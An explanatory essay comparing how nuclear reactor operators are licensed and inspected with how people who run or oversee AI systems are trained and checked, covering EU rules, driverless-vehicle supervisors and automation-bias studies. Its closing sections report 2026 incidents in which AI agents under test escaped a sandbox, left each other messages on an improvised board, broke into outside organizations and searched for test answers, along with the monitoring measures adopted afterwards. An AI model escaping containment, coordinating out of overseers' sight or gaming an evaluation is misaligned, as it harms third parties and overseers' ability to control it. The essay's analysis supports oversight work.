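Operators who oversee a fleet of reactors would need a different examination. Suppose one operator oversees ten reactors, and each has a 1 percent chance of a fault during any shift. If the faults are independent, the chance of two or more in the same shift is about 0.4 percent. With three shifts a day, that would happen more than four times a year on average. A candidate who had handled every fault perfectly on one reactor at a time would still be unprepared for simultaneous faults. These could be more frequent in real fleets, since a storm or a failed communications link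 could affect several reactors together.

A second proposal would change Part 55, the existing rules for operators' licenses. It is part of a wider package on reactor licensing, decommissioning and oversight. In February the NRC expected to publish the package in April, but *NRC Proposed Rules* (Health Physics Society, 2026) listed it with a date of June 5. The agency announced it in September. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists added "flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff" among the package's aims. First crews would gain most if this flexibility covers walk-throughs of unfinished plants, because the NRC staff had wanted to change the walk-through requirements for several years.

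Comments on the rule are due by November 9, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Eases Rules for Building Tiny Nuclear Power Plants*. Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026) reported that a presidential order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to overhaul its rules, and that officials said in March they were on target to finish by November 23. If the NRC keeps to both dates, it will have two weeks to consider the last comments and finish the rule.

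### Who should run the examination

Using generally licensed operators returns the United States partway to what Strauss wanted in 1954, and the NRC's own experience gives this some support. In 1987 the NRC voted three to two to require every operator to pass an NRC refresher examination during each six-year license. Operators found these examinations extremely stressful, and one shift supervisor said the week was worse than his year in Vietnam. Utilities feared that experienced people would quit. The staff also found that many failures resulted from weak training programs rather than weak individuals. In January 1994 the NRC stopped requiring its own refresher examinations and concentrated on overseeing the training programs.

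Inspecting a training program can correct a fault for everyone at once, which testing individuals does only indirectly. But the NRC had years of examination results when it made that decision. A new plant has no earlier classes whose failures could reveal a weak program.

Employer-run examinations are also easier to expand. Around 2009 the Nuclear Energy Institute expected 676 candidates from new plants between 2013 and 2017, including 275 in a single year, and warned that the NRC might not have enough examiners. Utilities never built most of those reactors, so the shortage did not occur. One could still occur if companies install hundreds of microreactors, although the NRC could hire more examiners and charge the owners for them.

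The main objection is that, under Part 53, the people who grade the examination work for the owner, which needs its candidates to pass. The institute itself warned that a shortage of licensed operators would delay fuel load, and the owner would bear the cost of that delay. NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky made a similar complaint in 1984, when the industry lobbied for easier experience requirements. He concluded that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members."

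Government examiners, like the owner's, may share mistaken beliefs about a new design that are taught in the course. But government examiners don't report to the plant's manager, and they have seen candidates at other plants.

Cheating has occurred both where a government regulator examines operators and where the owner examines its own. In 1981 the NRC discovered that two shift supervisors at Three Mile Island had cheated on its written examination. In 2014 the Navy expelled more than 30 sailors from its nuclear program after finding that staff at its Charleston training site had shared the answers to a qualification test. An owner that discovers cheating has more reason than a government examiner to keep quiet about it.

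Part 53 treats an examination as compromised if any activity, regardless of intent, affected its consistent administration or could have done so if nobody had noticed. This broad definition is wise because people can compromise an examination without meaning to. For example, an instructor who has seen the questions may spend an extra hour on the cooling pumps without deciding to help anyone. The rule does not require different people to teach the course and write the examination, so an owner with a small staff would have to arrange that separation itself.

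There is little evidence on whether higher scores lead to better operation. Collins reported an "excellent" correlation between candidates' results on the simulator and on the written and oral parts. Those who did badly on the simulator also showed marginal or inadequate knowledge in the oral test. This suggests that the examination was fairly consistent, especially as candidates sometimes had different examiners for the oral and simulator parts. But because it only compares one test with another, the correlation cannot show that people who passed comfortably later ran their reactors better than those who barely passed.

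Studying whether examination scores predict performance would meet the same obstacles as studying aptitude tests. Since serious errors are too rare to use, researchers could compare scores with more common events, such as missed alarms, procedural slips or poor results in surprise drills. Part 53 would provide half of the data, because it requires owners to keep each operator's examination papers, answers and grades, but only while the operator works at the plant. Owners may legally discard the records of operators dismissed for poor work as soon as they leave, although these are among the most informative cases.

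## Outside observers in training and testing

Part 53 lets a plant's owner train, examine and approve its own operators, so others have fewer chances to find out how good the training is. One remedy is to let in outside observers, people from another organization or country who watch or join the training, testing or operation without being responsible for it.

Hosts have admitted outsiders to spread a scarce skill, to have the program checked, and to win the trust of the public or of other countries. Each purpose calls for a different kind of visitor. A trainee from another power company needs weeks in a control room but doesn't need to publish anything. An inspector may need only an afternoon, but she must be free to arrive unannounced and report what she saw. The host usually chooses what to show a visitor it hopes to reassure.

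### Learning at someone else's plant

Engineers from other countries joined the *Savannah*'s early training classes. According to *NS Savannah*, the purpose was to promote the international advantages of peaceful nuclear power, so the invitation was at least partly publicity. The caption to CriticalPast's film clip *Nuclear Ship Savannah nuclear reactor engineers control room* also mentions the foreign students, and describes classes in several settings, including a mock-up control room with a reactor simulator. Neither account gives the students' number or nationalities, or says whether any later ran a reactor. The foreign students probably could not follow their American classmates onto the Navy's submarines, because those reactors were secret.

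Britain had a more practical reason to train foreigners, because it was selling them reactors. Calder Hall, on the coast of northwest England, opened in October 1956 with gas-cooled Magnox reactors. Britain sold the design to Italy and Japan, and a wooden hut opposite the station became a school for the operators of the new stations abroad, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Decommissioning the world's first commercial nuclear power station*. Unlike the first crews of the *Savannah* and Hallam, these trainees had a working plant of much the same design across the road. A film described by the Imperial War Museums shows students from around the world at lectures and demonstrations there, alongside British staff. The description does not mention any of them handling the controls.

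In April 1958 the prime minister told Parliament that "a high proportion" of places at the Calder school and at a reactor school at Harwell, Britain's main nuclear laboratory, had gone to students from the six countries of the new European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). Hansard (1958), the official record of Parliament, gives no figures. The member who asked the question also asked how the government was helping British firms to meet European buyers. In 1956 Britain had invited overseas governments to nominate officers for its reactor and isotope courses, but by March 1957 Malaya had sent only one medical officer, who studied isotopes (Hansard, 1957).

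The United States taught more foreigners but gave them less preparation for operating a plant. Its International School of Nuclear Science and Engineering, near Chicago, opened in March 1955 with 40 students from 20 countries. The course lasted seven months and covered only unclassified material. According to Argonne National Laboratory, which ran the school, 800 students had attended by the time it closed in 1965.

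The laboratory's count for 1959 was 420 students from 41 countries, including the United States. But *United States Training of Foreign Nationals in Nuclear Science and Engineering*, an Atomic Energy Commission paper, lists about 300 foreigners from 43 countries by the end of 1957, plus about 85 Americans. The number of countries can't have fallen, so at least one of the counts is wrong. Anyone who wanted to specialize would need more training and experience afterwards, according to the paper.

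In the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Nuclear Education and Training Programs of Potential Interest to Utilities* (1968), five American power companies said they were willing to let people from other power companies spend time on shift, provided this did not conflict with the host companies' own training.

| Plant | What the host offered | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dresden, Illinois | Observation | For trainees on the course run by General Electric, a reactor vendor |
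| Indian Point 1, New York | Private arrangements with other utilities | The host's operating and training needs came first |
| Big Rock Point, Michigan | Work experience for utilities and other organizations | The same, under a written policy |
| Humboldt Bay, California | Eight to ten weeks on shift | About six trainees at a time, including the host's own |
| Yankee, Massachusetts | Informal arrangements for New England's nuclear plants | As little disruption as possible |

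These offers were modest. Humboldt Bay could take six trainees at a time, two on each of three shifts, and roughly 30 to 40 a year. That is about the operating staff of one new plant, if the host sent none of its own trainees. The stay was also shorter than the vendors wanted. General Electric, which had supplied Humboldt Bay's reactor, recommended 12 to 16 weeks of observation, Combustion Engineering allowed about four months, and Babcock and Wilcox planned for three to five months.

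The Atomic Energy Commission ran its own program for American companies at sites such as Hanford and the reactor testing station in Idaho. More than 365 people had taken part since 1957, or about 33 a year. Some were specialists who came alone, and others came as the entire first crew of a power reactor.

Gulf General Atomic, which sold gas-cooled reactors, had a more ambitious plan, in which its customers' trainees would earn licenses at a working plant of the same type before moving to their own. The trainees would have made real decisions there instead of watching for weeks, but the plant's owner had to be willing to let people who would soon leave take the controls.

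### Secrecy

Secrecy rules can limit what a host teaches outsiders. *Implanting a Discipline* (Johnston, 2009), a history of nuclear engineering as a profession, describes how American security rules kept foreigners out of most nuclear sites after the Second World War. The Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology, founded in 1950 to teach classified material, admitted only US citizens. Britain was in some ways stricter, and restricted information about reactors, instruments and even radiation protection. Until the mid-1950s, these countries had no open courses or journals in the field, and few books.

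The case for these rules was strong at the time, because a reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, and much of what people know about power reactors applies to reactors built to make plutonium. But the rules also kept safety knowledge from people who had no interest in bombs. Even within one country, admitting the right outsider could matter a great deal. In 1946, a short-lived school at Oak Ridge took about fifty people from industry, universities and the armed forces, including Rickover, who later headed the Navy's reactor program.

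Governments dealt with the problem by sharing some material with outsiders and withholding the rest. The school near Chicago taught foreigners reactor theory and technology but left out classified material. Harwell held an open day in May 1956, after ten years of strict security, and visitors could wander "almost at will", according to Learning on Screen's newsreel *Atoms for Peace (Harwell Open Day)* (1956). A government can also admit a few foreigners to secret training. The US Navy's nuclear training program now exchanges personnel with Britain and Australia, according to the South Carolina Department of Commerce.

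Dividing the material into open and secret parts works well for teaching but less well for checking. Whoever decides what is secret can hide an embarrassing fault, and an exchange officer who finds one can tell his own navy but not the public. A company that wants to protect its designs has the same temptation to hide faults. It can reduce suspicion by letting a cleared inspector see everything and decide independently whether the secret parts include a safety problem.

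### Inspectors and accreditors

The U.S. Department of Commerce ended its 1960 safety booklet on the *Savannah* with a list of the bodies that had reviewed the ship's safety or design, including the Coast Guard, the American Bureau of Shipping, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The booklet described the crew's training as extensive but listed no one who had reviewed the course.

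Federal rules require a reactor's owner to let NRC inspectors examine its premises, records and activities. Inspectors stationed at a plant can go wherever its regular employees can, once they meet the same entry requirements, and the staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Inspectors regularly watch licensed operators in simulator refresher training and at work in the control room. In aviation, a charter company must give an FAA inspector an observer's seat in the cockpit or a forward passenger seat with a headset. The passenger seat will be useful in air taxis that have only one pilot's seat.

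Access is of little use to an inspector who can't judge what she sees. In the late 1960s, a federal center offered the staff of public health agencies a two-week course on reactor hazards. Students needed a degree in science or engineering, and they practiced reviewing and writing emergency plans for a plant and its surroundings. An official who has tried to write such a plan is more likely to notice what an owner's plan omits.

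The industry also checks itself. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It accredits their training programs through the National Academy for Nuclear Training, in three stages:

1. The utility evaluates its own program against the industry's objectives and writes a report.
2. A team of INPO staff and people from other utilities visits. They read lesson plans, interview trainees and instructors, and watch classes and simulator sessions.
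3. The utility's managers answer questions before an accrediting board, which includes members from outside the nuclear industry.

The board can grant, renew, or withdraw a program's accreditation, or put the program on probation until the utility corrects it. Withdrawal does not cancel any operator's license. But the NRC accepts accreditation as evidence that a utility's training meets federal rules, so a utility that lost it would have to prove this another way, probably under much closer inspection.

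The NRC in turn watches INPO. The two meet every year under a written agreement, and the public can attend. NRC's *Public Involvement in Operator Licensing* lists these meetings and the agency's annual reports on how well training works at operating plants. At the meetings, the public can learn how accreditation works in general, but not how a particular plant did.

New designs may change who gets accredited. In November 2021 NuScale, a company developing small reactors, told the NRC that it planned a central training school for all its customers, which it would own and INPO would accredit. In March 2022, NRC staff asked about a plan to require less education and experience of NuScale operators than of operators at other plants. A single school would let accreditors examine one program thoroughly instead of many, but any mistake in the course would reach every crew at once. The customer expected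 to be the first to use the school canceled its project in November 2023.

### Reviews before startup

Two international bodies review new nuclear plants before their first startup. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded in 1989 in response to Chernobyl, sends experienced people from other plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends a team when a government invites it. The team usually spends two to three weeks at the plant, reading documents, interviewing staff and watching them work.

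Besides training, both reviews cover operations, maintenance, radiation protection, emergency plans and how plant staff learn from mistakes made elsewhere. IAEA reviewers examine training separately and can compare what the course is meant to teach with what people do at the control panels.

Suppose the reviewers watch a crew practice responding to a pump failure and see the instructor prompt an operator who has missed an alarm. They check the records and find that instructors routinely pass trainees after prompting them. The reviewers would recommend that the plant define an unaided pass and retrain its instructors. About 18 months later, a smaller team would return and judge whether the plant had resolved the problem, made satisfactory progress, or done too little.

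This schedule is a problem for a first crew because the plant may well load its fuel and start up within those 18 months. The follow-up can then find that operators have been running a reactor with a known weakness. Because the reviewers only advise, the national regulator would have to read their report and make the correction a condition of loading fuel.

Reviewers from older plants are good at recognizing weak teaching, because mistakes such as giving away answers are much the same at any reactor. They are less able to tell whether the course describes a new design correctly, since they too would have to learn the design from its vendor.

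### Whether openness won trust

There is very little evidence that admitting outsiders made anyone more willing to accept nuclear power. The organizations that ran these programs counted students and countries, but they did not report asking participants for their views before and after the programs or comparing them with similar people who had not attended.

Reactor sales are a poor substitute for direct evidence about the British schools. Delegates from 48 countries attended the opening of Calder Hall, according to *60 years since the day that changed the nuclear industry* (2016), and two countries, Italy and Japan, bought the design. Italy belonged to Euratom, whose students filled many places at the schools, but the other five members did not buy a Magnox station, and Japan was not a member. Price, politics and competition from American reactors must have mattered more than the training.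 Japan's decision also drew much public criticism at home.

The *Savannah* was built for display, and Phelps recalls a glass viewing area around the engine and reactor rooms, which the crew called the "fish bowl". Visitors may have been reassured to see that the ship had nothing to hide in those rooms, but they could learn almost nothing from watching a calm crew about how it would handle an accident.

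A survey of such visitors would also have to account for who chooses to come. If 80 percent of people leaving a reactor's visitor center supported nuclear power and only 50 percent of the public did, the visit might have changed many minds or none, because supporters are more likely to visit. A fair test would pick visitors by lottery from a list of applicants and later question both the winners and the losers. This would be cheap, and a company opening a new kind of plant could do it in its first year.

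### Distracted crews and dependent observers

Observers can disrupt operations and training. The five American utilities were evidently worried about this, since most of them put their own operations or training first. Two observers in a control room will ask questions, and an operator who is explaining one gauge to them may miss a change in another. The risk is greater with a first crew, which has less attention to spare than an experienced one.

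A host can limit the number of observers, as Humboldt Bay did, and let the shift supervisor send visitors out at any time. Airlines ban unnecessary conversation during takeoff and landing, and a reactor crew can do the same during startup. In a simulator, observers can often watch from the instructor's booth, out of the crew's sight. The supervisor should be able to send out trainees and guests but not inspectors, because otherwise a crew could remove the inspectors whenever things went badly.

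People also behave better when they know someone is watching. But operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant slept on shift during months when the NRC had inspectors assigned there. Letting inspectors go anywhere helps only if they also visit in the middle of the night.

An observer's independence depends largely on who admits them, who employs them and who reads what they write.

| Observer | Access | Depends on | Reports to |
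|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign engineers in the *Savannah*'s classes | Classes, and possibly the simulator | An American invitation | Presumably their own employers |
| Students at Calder Hall | Lectures and demonstrations | The British authority that ran the school and designed the reactor | Their own employers |
| Trainees from other US utilities | Weeks on shift | The host's goodwill | Their own employers |
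| NRC inspectors | Premises, records and activities, without notice | The government | The NRC, which publishes most inspection reports |
| INPO accreditation teams | The training program, on an agreed visit | The utilities, which fund INPO | The utility and the accrediting board |
| World Association reviewers | The plant, on an agreed visit | The operators, which fund the association | The plant's operator and the association |
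| IAEA reviewers | The plant, on an agreed visit | An invitation from the government | The government, and usually the public later |

The trainees at Humboldt Bay were there to learn, and a trainee who complained about the host's procedures would have put his colleagues' places at risk. Visitors who hope to be invited back have good reason to be polite, so their visits are not reliable checks on a plant, although they sometimes produce useful private warnings.

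Utilities pay for INPO, but each also wants it to be strict with the others, because an accident at one harms them all, as Three Mile Island did. That incentive weakens when a new plant's design is so different that the public would not blame the other utilities for its failures.

### Reviews that stay confidential

INPO and the World Association of Nuclear Operators generally keep their reports on individual plants confidential. They argue that staff speak more freely when their words won't appear in a newspaper, and that managers will invite criticism if competitors and lawyers can't use it. In 1992 a US appeals court accepted a similar argument and let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

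Confidentiality can help reviewers get candid answers, but it also removes the pressure to act. INPO knew about the weak management at Peach Bottom about three years before the NRC shut the reactor down. People living nearby could not have known that the industry's own inspectors were worried.

The IAEA's practice suggests that reviews can be frank even when their findings are published. Its reports on plants become public after about 90 days unless the government objects, and governments keep inviting its review teams. This evidence is not conclusive, because a government that expects a bad report can decline to invite a team. A plant could also keep the interviews private and publish the findings, with a deadline for correcting each one.

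Publishing only industry averages, another common compromise, would not work for a first plant. Averaging the results of forty similar reactors hides each plant's results, but a first plant has no others to be averaged with. Its owner therefore has to choose between publishing the plant's own findings and publishing nothing.

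## What is asked of people who run or oversee AI systems

Someone outside the company usually checks whether a reactor's operators are competent, even if the findings stay confidential. People who run AI systems rarely face such a check, and the rules on their competence depend heavily on their job.

| Job | Example | What the person can do about a fault | Rules on competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running training and tests | An engineer testing an unreleased model's hacking skills | Stop the run or cut off its network | Almost none outside the company |
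| Deploying and monitoring agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools | A manager whose agents answer customers and issue refunds | Withdraw the agents' access | A general literacy duty in the EU, with stricter duties for some uses |
| Using AI at work | A radiologist with an AI aid, or the remote supervisor of a driverless bus | Reject the advice, or stop the bus | EU duties from 2027 and 2028, and national vehicle rules |

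Anyone in these jobs can be a human overseer, a person who monitors an AI system and can correct or stop it. The engineer with the unreleased model has the most in common with a reactor's first crew, because nobody has run that model before.

### The EU's rules for overseers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the broadest rules. Its oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, including software that sorts job applicants and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. In the Act, "operator" mainly refers to organizations, such as the system's supplier or the business using it, so the employee who runs or oversees the system is usually not an operator in that sense.

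The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a business that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The business must also support them, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Authority matters as much as knowledge, because a clerk who notices that a hiring system rejects every applicant over fifty can do little if only the department head may switch it off.

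The supplier has a matching duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, it must provide the system in a form that lets overseers do the following, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
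- stop it safely.

Neither article specifies hours of training, a syllabus or an examination, so the employer decides what is "necessary". One hospital might reasonably give a radiologist two days of practice with known errors, while another might show a short video and also claim to comply. A law covering both hiring software and medical devices can hardly set one course for everyone. The Commission has to publish guidelines on both articles, which could make the duty more precise.

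The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera images. At least two competent and trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it (Blue Note Logic, *Deployers's obligations*), although the Act allows exceptions for some police and border work.

A separate duty, in Article 4, covers AI literacy and applies to ordinary systems as well as high-risk ones. It used to require companies to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy among staff who operate or use AI. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, weakened the duty, so that companies must now take measures to "support the development" of literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out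 both versions. Lawmakers explained that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones in particular. Neither version requires a test, but officials could previously ask whether staff knew enough, and now they can ask mainly whether the company took steps to help them learn.

The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, the delay is 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products.

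| Duty | Original start | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | February 2, 2025 | Weaker version in force since July 27, 2026 |
| Trained overseers for listed uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Trained overseers for AI in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The Commission can limit the supplier's duties under Article 14 where other product law gives equal protection, though that power does not extend to the employer's duty under Article 26.

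The Act also excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A bank will therefore need a trained overseer for its credit software, but a laboratory testing whether a model can break into computers needs none under these articles. The exclusion makes sense if tests stay inside the laboratory. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not obviously cover a model that gets out of the laboratory by accident.

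### Supervisors and test drivers

Rules for automated vehicles are much more specific about the person overseeing the system, because lawmakers know roughly what the job involves. Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021 if a "technical supervisor" is available, who doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. When the vehicle meets something it can't handle, it stops in a safe place and proposes a maneuver, which the supervisor can approve or refuse. The supervisor can also shut the driving system down and must contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped itself.

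An ordinance of 2022 set out who could do this job. The supervisor needed:

- a qualification as an engineer or state-certified technician in a field such as automotive, mechanical or electrical engineering
- a driver's license for that class of vehicle
- training from the manufacturer on the vehicle
- a record showing that the person was reliable.

The ordinance required both general education and training on a particular machine, much as reactor owners do. It favored people who understand why the machine stopped over those who have driven the route. A bus driver with twenty years' experience but no technical diploma would not qualify, although she might judge a blocked road better than a young engineer.

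California's rules for testing self-driving cars, which date from 2014, require the test driver to either drive or actively monitor the vehicle and to be able to take over immediately. Drivers need three years of licensed driving and a nearly clean driving record, with no drunk-driving conviction in the previous ten years. The manufacturer must run a training program and send the state an outline of it. The training covers the system's abilities and limits, rides with an experienced test driver, practice at the wheel, and defensive driving, including recovery from dangerous situations.

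The state sees the training outline but does not examine the drivers, who hold an ordinary driver's license and are otherwise qualified only by their employer. The state also can't tell from an outline whether a driver will still be watching the road in the third hour of an uneventful night shift.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with an automated test vehicle. The National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in November 2019.

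The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as one or correctly predicted her path. At a little over 40 miles an hour, the car covered more than 300 feet in that time. An attentive driver who saw her at that distance could have stopped in under 200 feet, though in the dark a driver might have seen her later than the sensors did. When the software recognized an emergency, it delayed hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and was relying on the operator to brake.

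The operator had completed Uber's training and knew that company rules prohibited using a phone at the wheel. She spent about a third of the drive looking down toward a phone streaming a television program, and looked up about one second before the impact. The investigators called this a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that nearly always works.

Until October 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one behind the wheel and one recording events on a computer. It then removed the second person and gave both jobs to the driver. Uber had regarded the second person as a data recorder, but the investigators found that removing that person had also removed a safeguard. A second person would probably have objected to the driver watching a television program.

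Uber could also have caught the habit by reviewing recordings from the camera that pointed at the driver in each car, but supervisors rarely did. The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to counter complacency among the contributing factors. It also criticized Arizona for allowing tests without first reviewing companies' safety plans.

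After the crash, Uber put two people back in each car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. More instruction on the software would have done little for an operator who already knew she had to watch the road. The crash is strong evidence that an employer has to check how overseers behave after training, but we can't tell from one crash how often a second person would prevent one.

### Does training help people catch a machine's errors?

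Experiments suggest that some training helps, but not reliably. Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), had people fly a simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs, with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the aid, but no better at noticing events the aid had missed. Pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error.

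The result for pairs casts doubt on safeguards that rely on a second person, including Europe's rule on remote identification. If both people look at the same match on the same screen, the second may agree with the machine just as the first did. The Uber case is a little different because the second person could have watched the driver as well as the road.

Letting trainees experience an automated aid's failures seems to reduce complacency more than warning them that it can fail. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey asked 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could. The first group later checked more of the evidence before accepting the aid's advice. The training reduced complacency without eliminating it, and the sample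 was too small to measure the benefit precisely.

A 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, provided a more realistic test. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received the model's unaltered advice. For the other group, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

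| Group | Average diagnostic score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered advice | 84.9 percent |
| Errors in three of six cases | 73.3 percent |

After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Twenty hours of training did not fully protect the physicians, even though they could consult other sources and were free to ignore the model. Untrained physicians might have done even worse, but the trial can't show whether the training helped because every participant had taken it.

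Experience in the underlying job may protect people more, though still not completely. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. All groups rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, the figure fell to about 20 percent for inexperienced radiologists and 46 percent for very experienced ones. An employer choosing an overseer for a medical system should therefore care at least as much about the person's medical skill as about a course in AI.

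General knowledge of AI may make people overconfident. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser* (Fernandes et al., 2026), 246 people worked on logic problems with ChatGPT's help and overestimated their scores. Those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. The study did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so the knowledge may not have caused the overconfidence. Still, the finding gives little support to an AI literacy duty that a company can satisfy with a general course.

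None of these experiments involved people supervising a large number of agents for days. The participants had one piece of advice in front of them and a reason to consider it. Staff at an AI laboratory may first have to work out which of many thousands of actions to examine.

### How tests at OpenAI reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. The test was supposed to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open internet access. The models got out through a shared service that supplied them with software, then searched elsewhere for the test's answers.

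Staff had several chances to notice. The following dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to the hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
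| July 5 | An outage, then signs that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 19–20 | Another alert, then evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

The break-in took place between July 11 and 13, two weeks after the on-call staff let the test continue. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data were affected. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own models were probably responsible.

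Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company acknowledged that some signals could have led to an earlier response. Its incident response leaders had not recognized the importance of the message board when they dealt with the outage. The company also wrote that such behavior may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take experts from several teams.

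The people on call in June had enough information, since they had found both the test and the message board, but they judged it wrongly. OpenAI did not describe their training or their authority to stop a test, so we can't tell whether they lacked knowledge, feared interrupting valuable work, or followed an instruction that made sense for less capable models. An engineer used to agents doing strange things in a hacking test could easily have taken this for one more of them.

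The set-up also contributed. In May, OpenAI had unintentionally given agents tasks they could not complete without internet access, and the agents spent a long time looking for ways around the restrictions. Many agents also shared one set of credentials for the software service, which let them leave messages for each other without breaking into anything.

No human team could have read everything the agents wrote. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files in its August 2026 review of the incident. Reading these at ten seconds each would take one person about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

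### The incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models, two named and one internal, had also breached three real organizations during cybersecurity tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. A harmful software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfigured tests. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

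A misconfigured test is a different problem from a deliberate escape through an unknown flaw. Operators can use a checklist before a test to find out whether it is connected to the real internet by mistake, much as a reactor crew checks its valve positions before startup. The gap between the first breach in April and the disclosure in July suggests that checking beforehand matters more than hoping to notice a breach afterwards.

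Both companies investigated themselves first, and each had an interest in describing the problem as technical. OpenAI also gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access for an independent assessment. That assessment mainly covered what the models did, so the public knows much less about how the staff were trained or how many were on duty.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI changed its networks, its model training and what it expects of the people on call. Automated monitors now read the models' written reasoning and actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

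The 30-minute rule may be the most important change for the staff. In June, the people on call apparently needed a reason to stop the test. Under the new rule, they must show that continuing is safe, which makes it easier for a tired engineer to interrupt an expensive test at three in the morning.

The rule depends on few false alarms. Suppose the monitors review a million runs a day and wrongly send a page for one in 100,000. Staff would get ten false pages a day and could soon start dismissing pages that are only probably false. OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate comes from applying a monitor to an incident the company had already studied closely, so it is weaker evidence of how well monitors would catch the next one.

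The company is also writing down which behaviors require escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause a test or approve its restart. These are sensible responses to the confusion in June and July. The published incident response plan includes no course, drill or examination for the people who will be paged.

Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Pauses give a company time to fix a set-up, but they do not by themselves make anyone better at supervising the next test.

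It is too early to judge the changes. On September 20 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused other work with its most capable models. An agent had got out again, but this time the company reacted within days instead of weeks.

### Embedded evaluators

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, people from outside organizations who would work inside the company. Anthropic committed to do this without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment.

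An embedded evaluator could see things that a visitor invited after an incident cannot. In OpenAI's case, such a person might have heard about the message board in May and asked why the tests were still running. The evaluator would need access to security alerts and internal discussions as well as to the models. They would also need to be able to report to someone other than the managers running the tests, because those managers could overrule them.

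By early October, less than four weeks after making their promises, neither company appeared to have published who its evaluators would be, what they could see, or whether they could stop a test or speak publicly. On September 29 both companies also signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, and the Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. An auditor who reviews controls once a year would also see much less than an evaluator who works on site.

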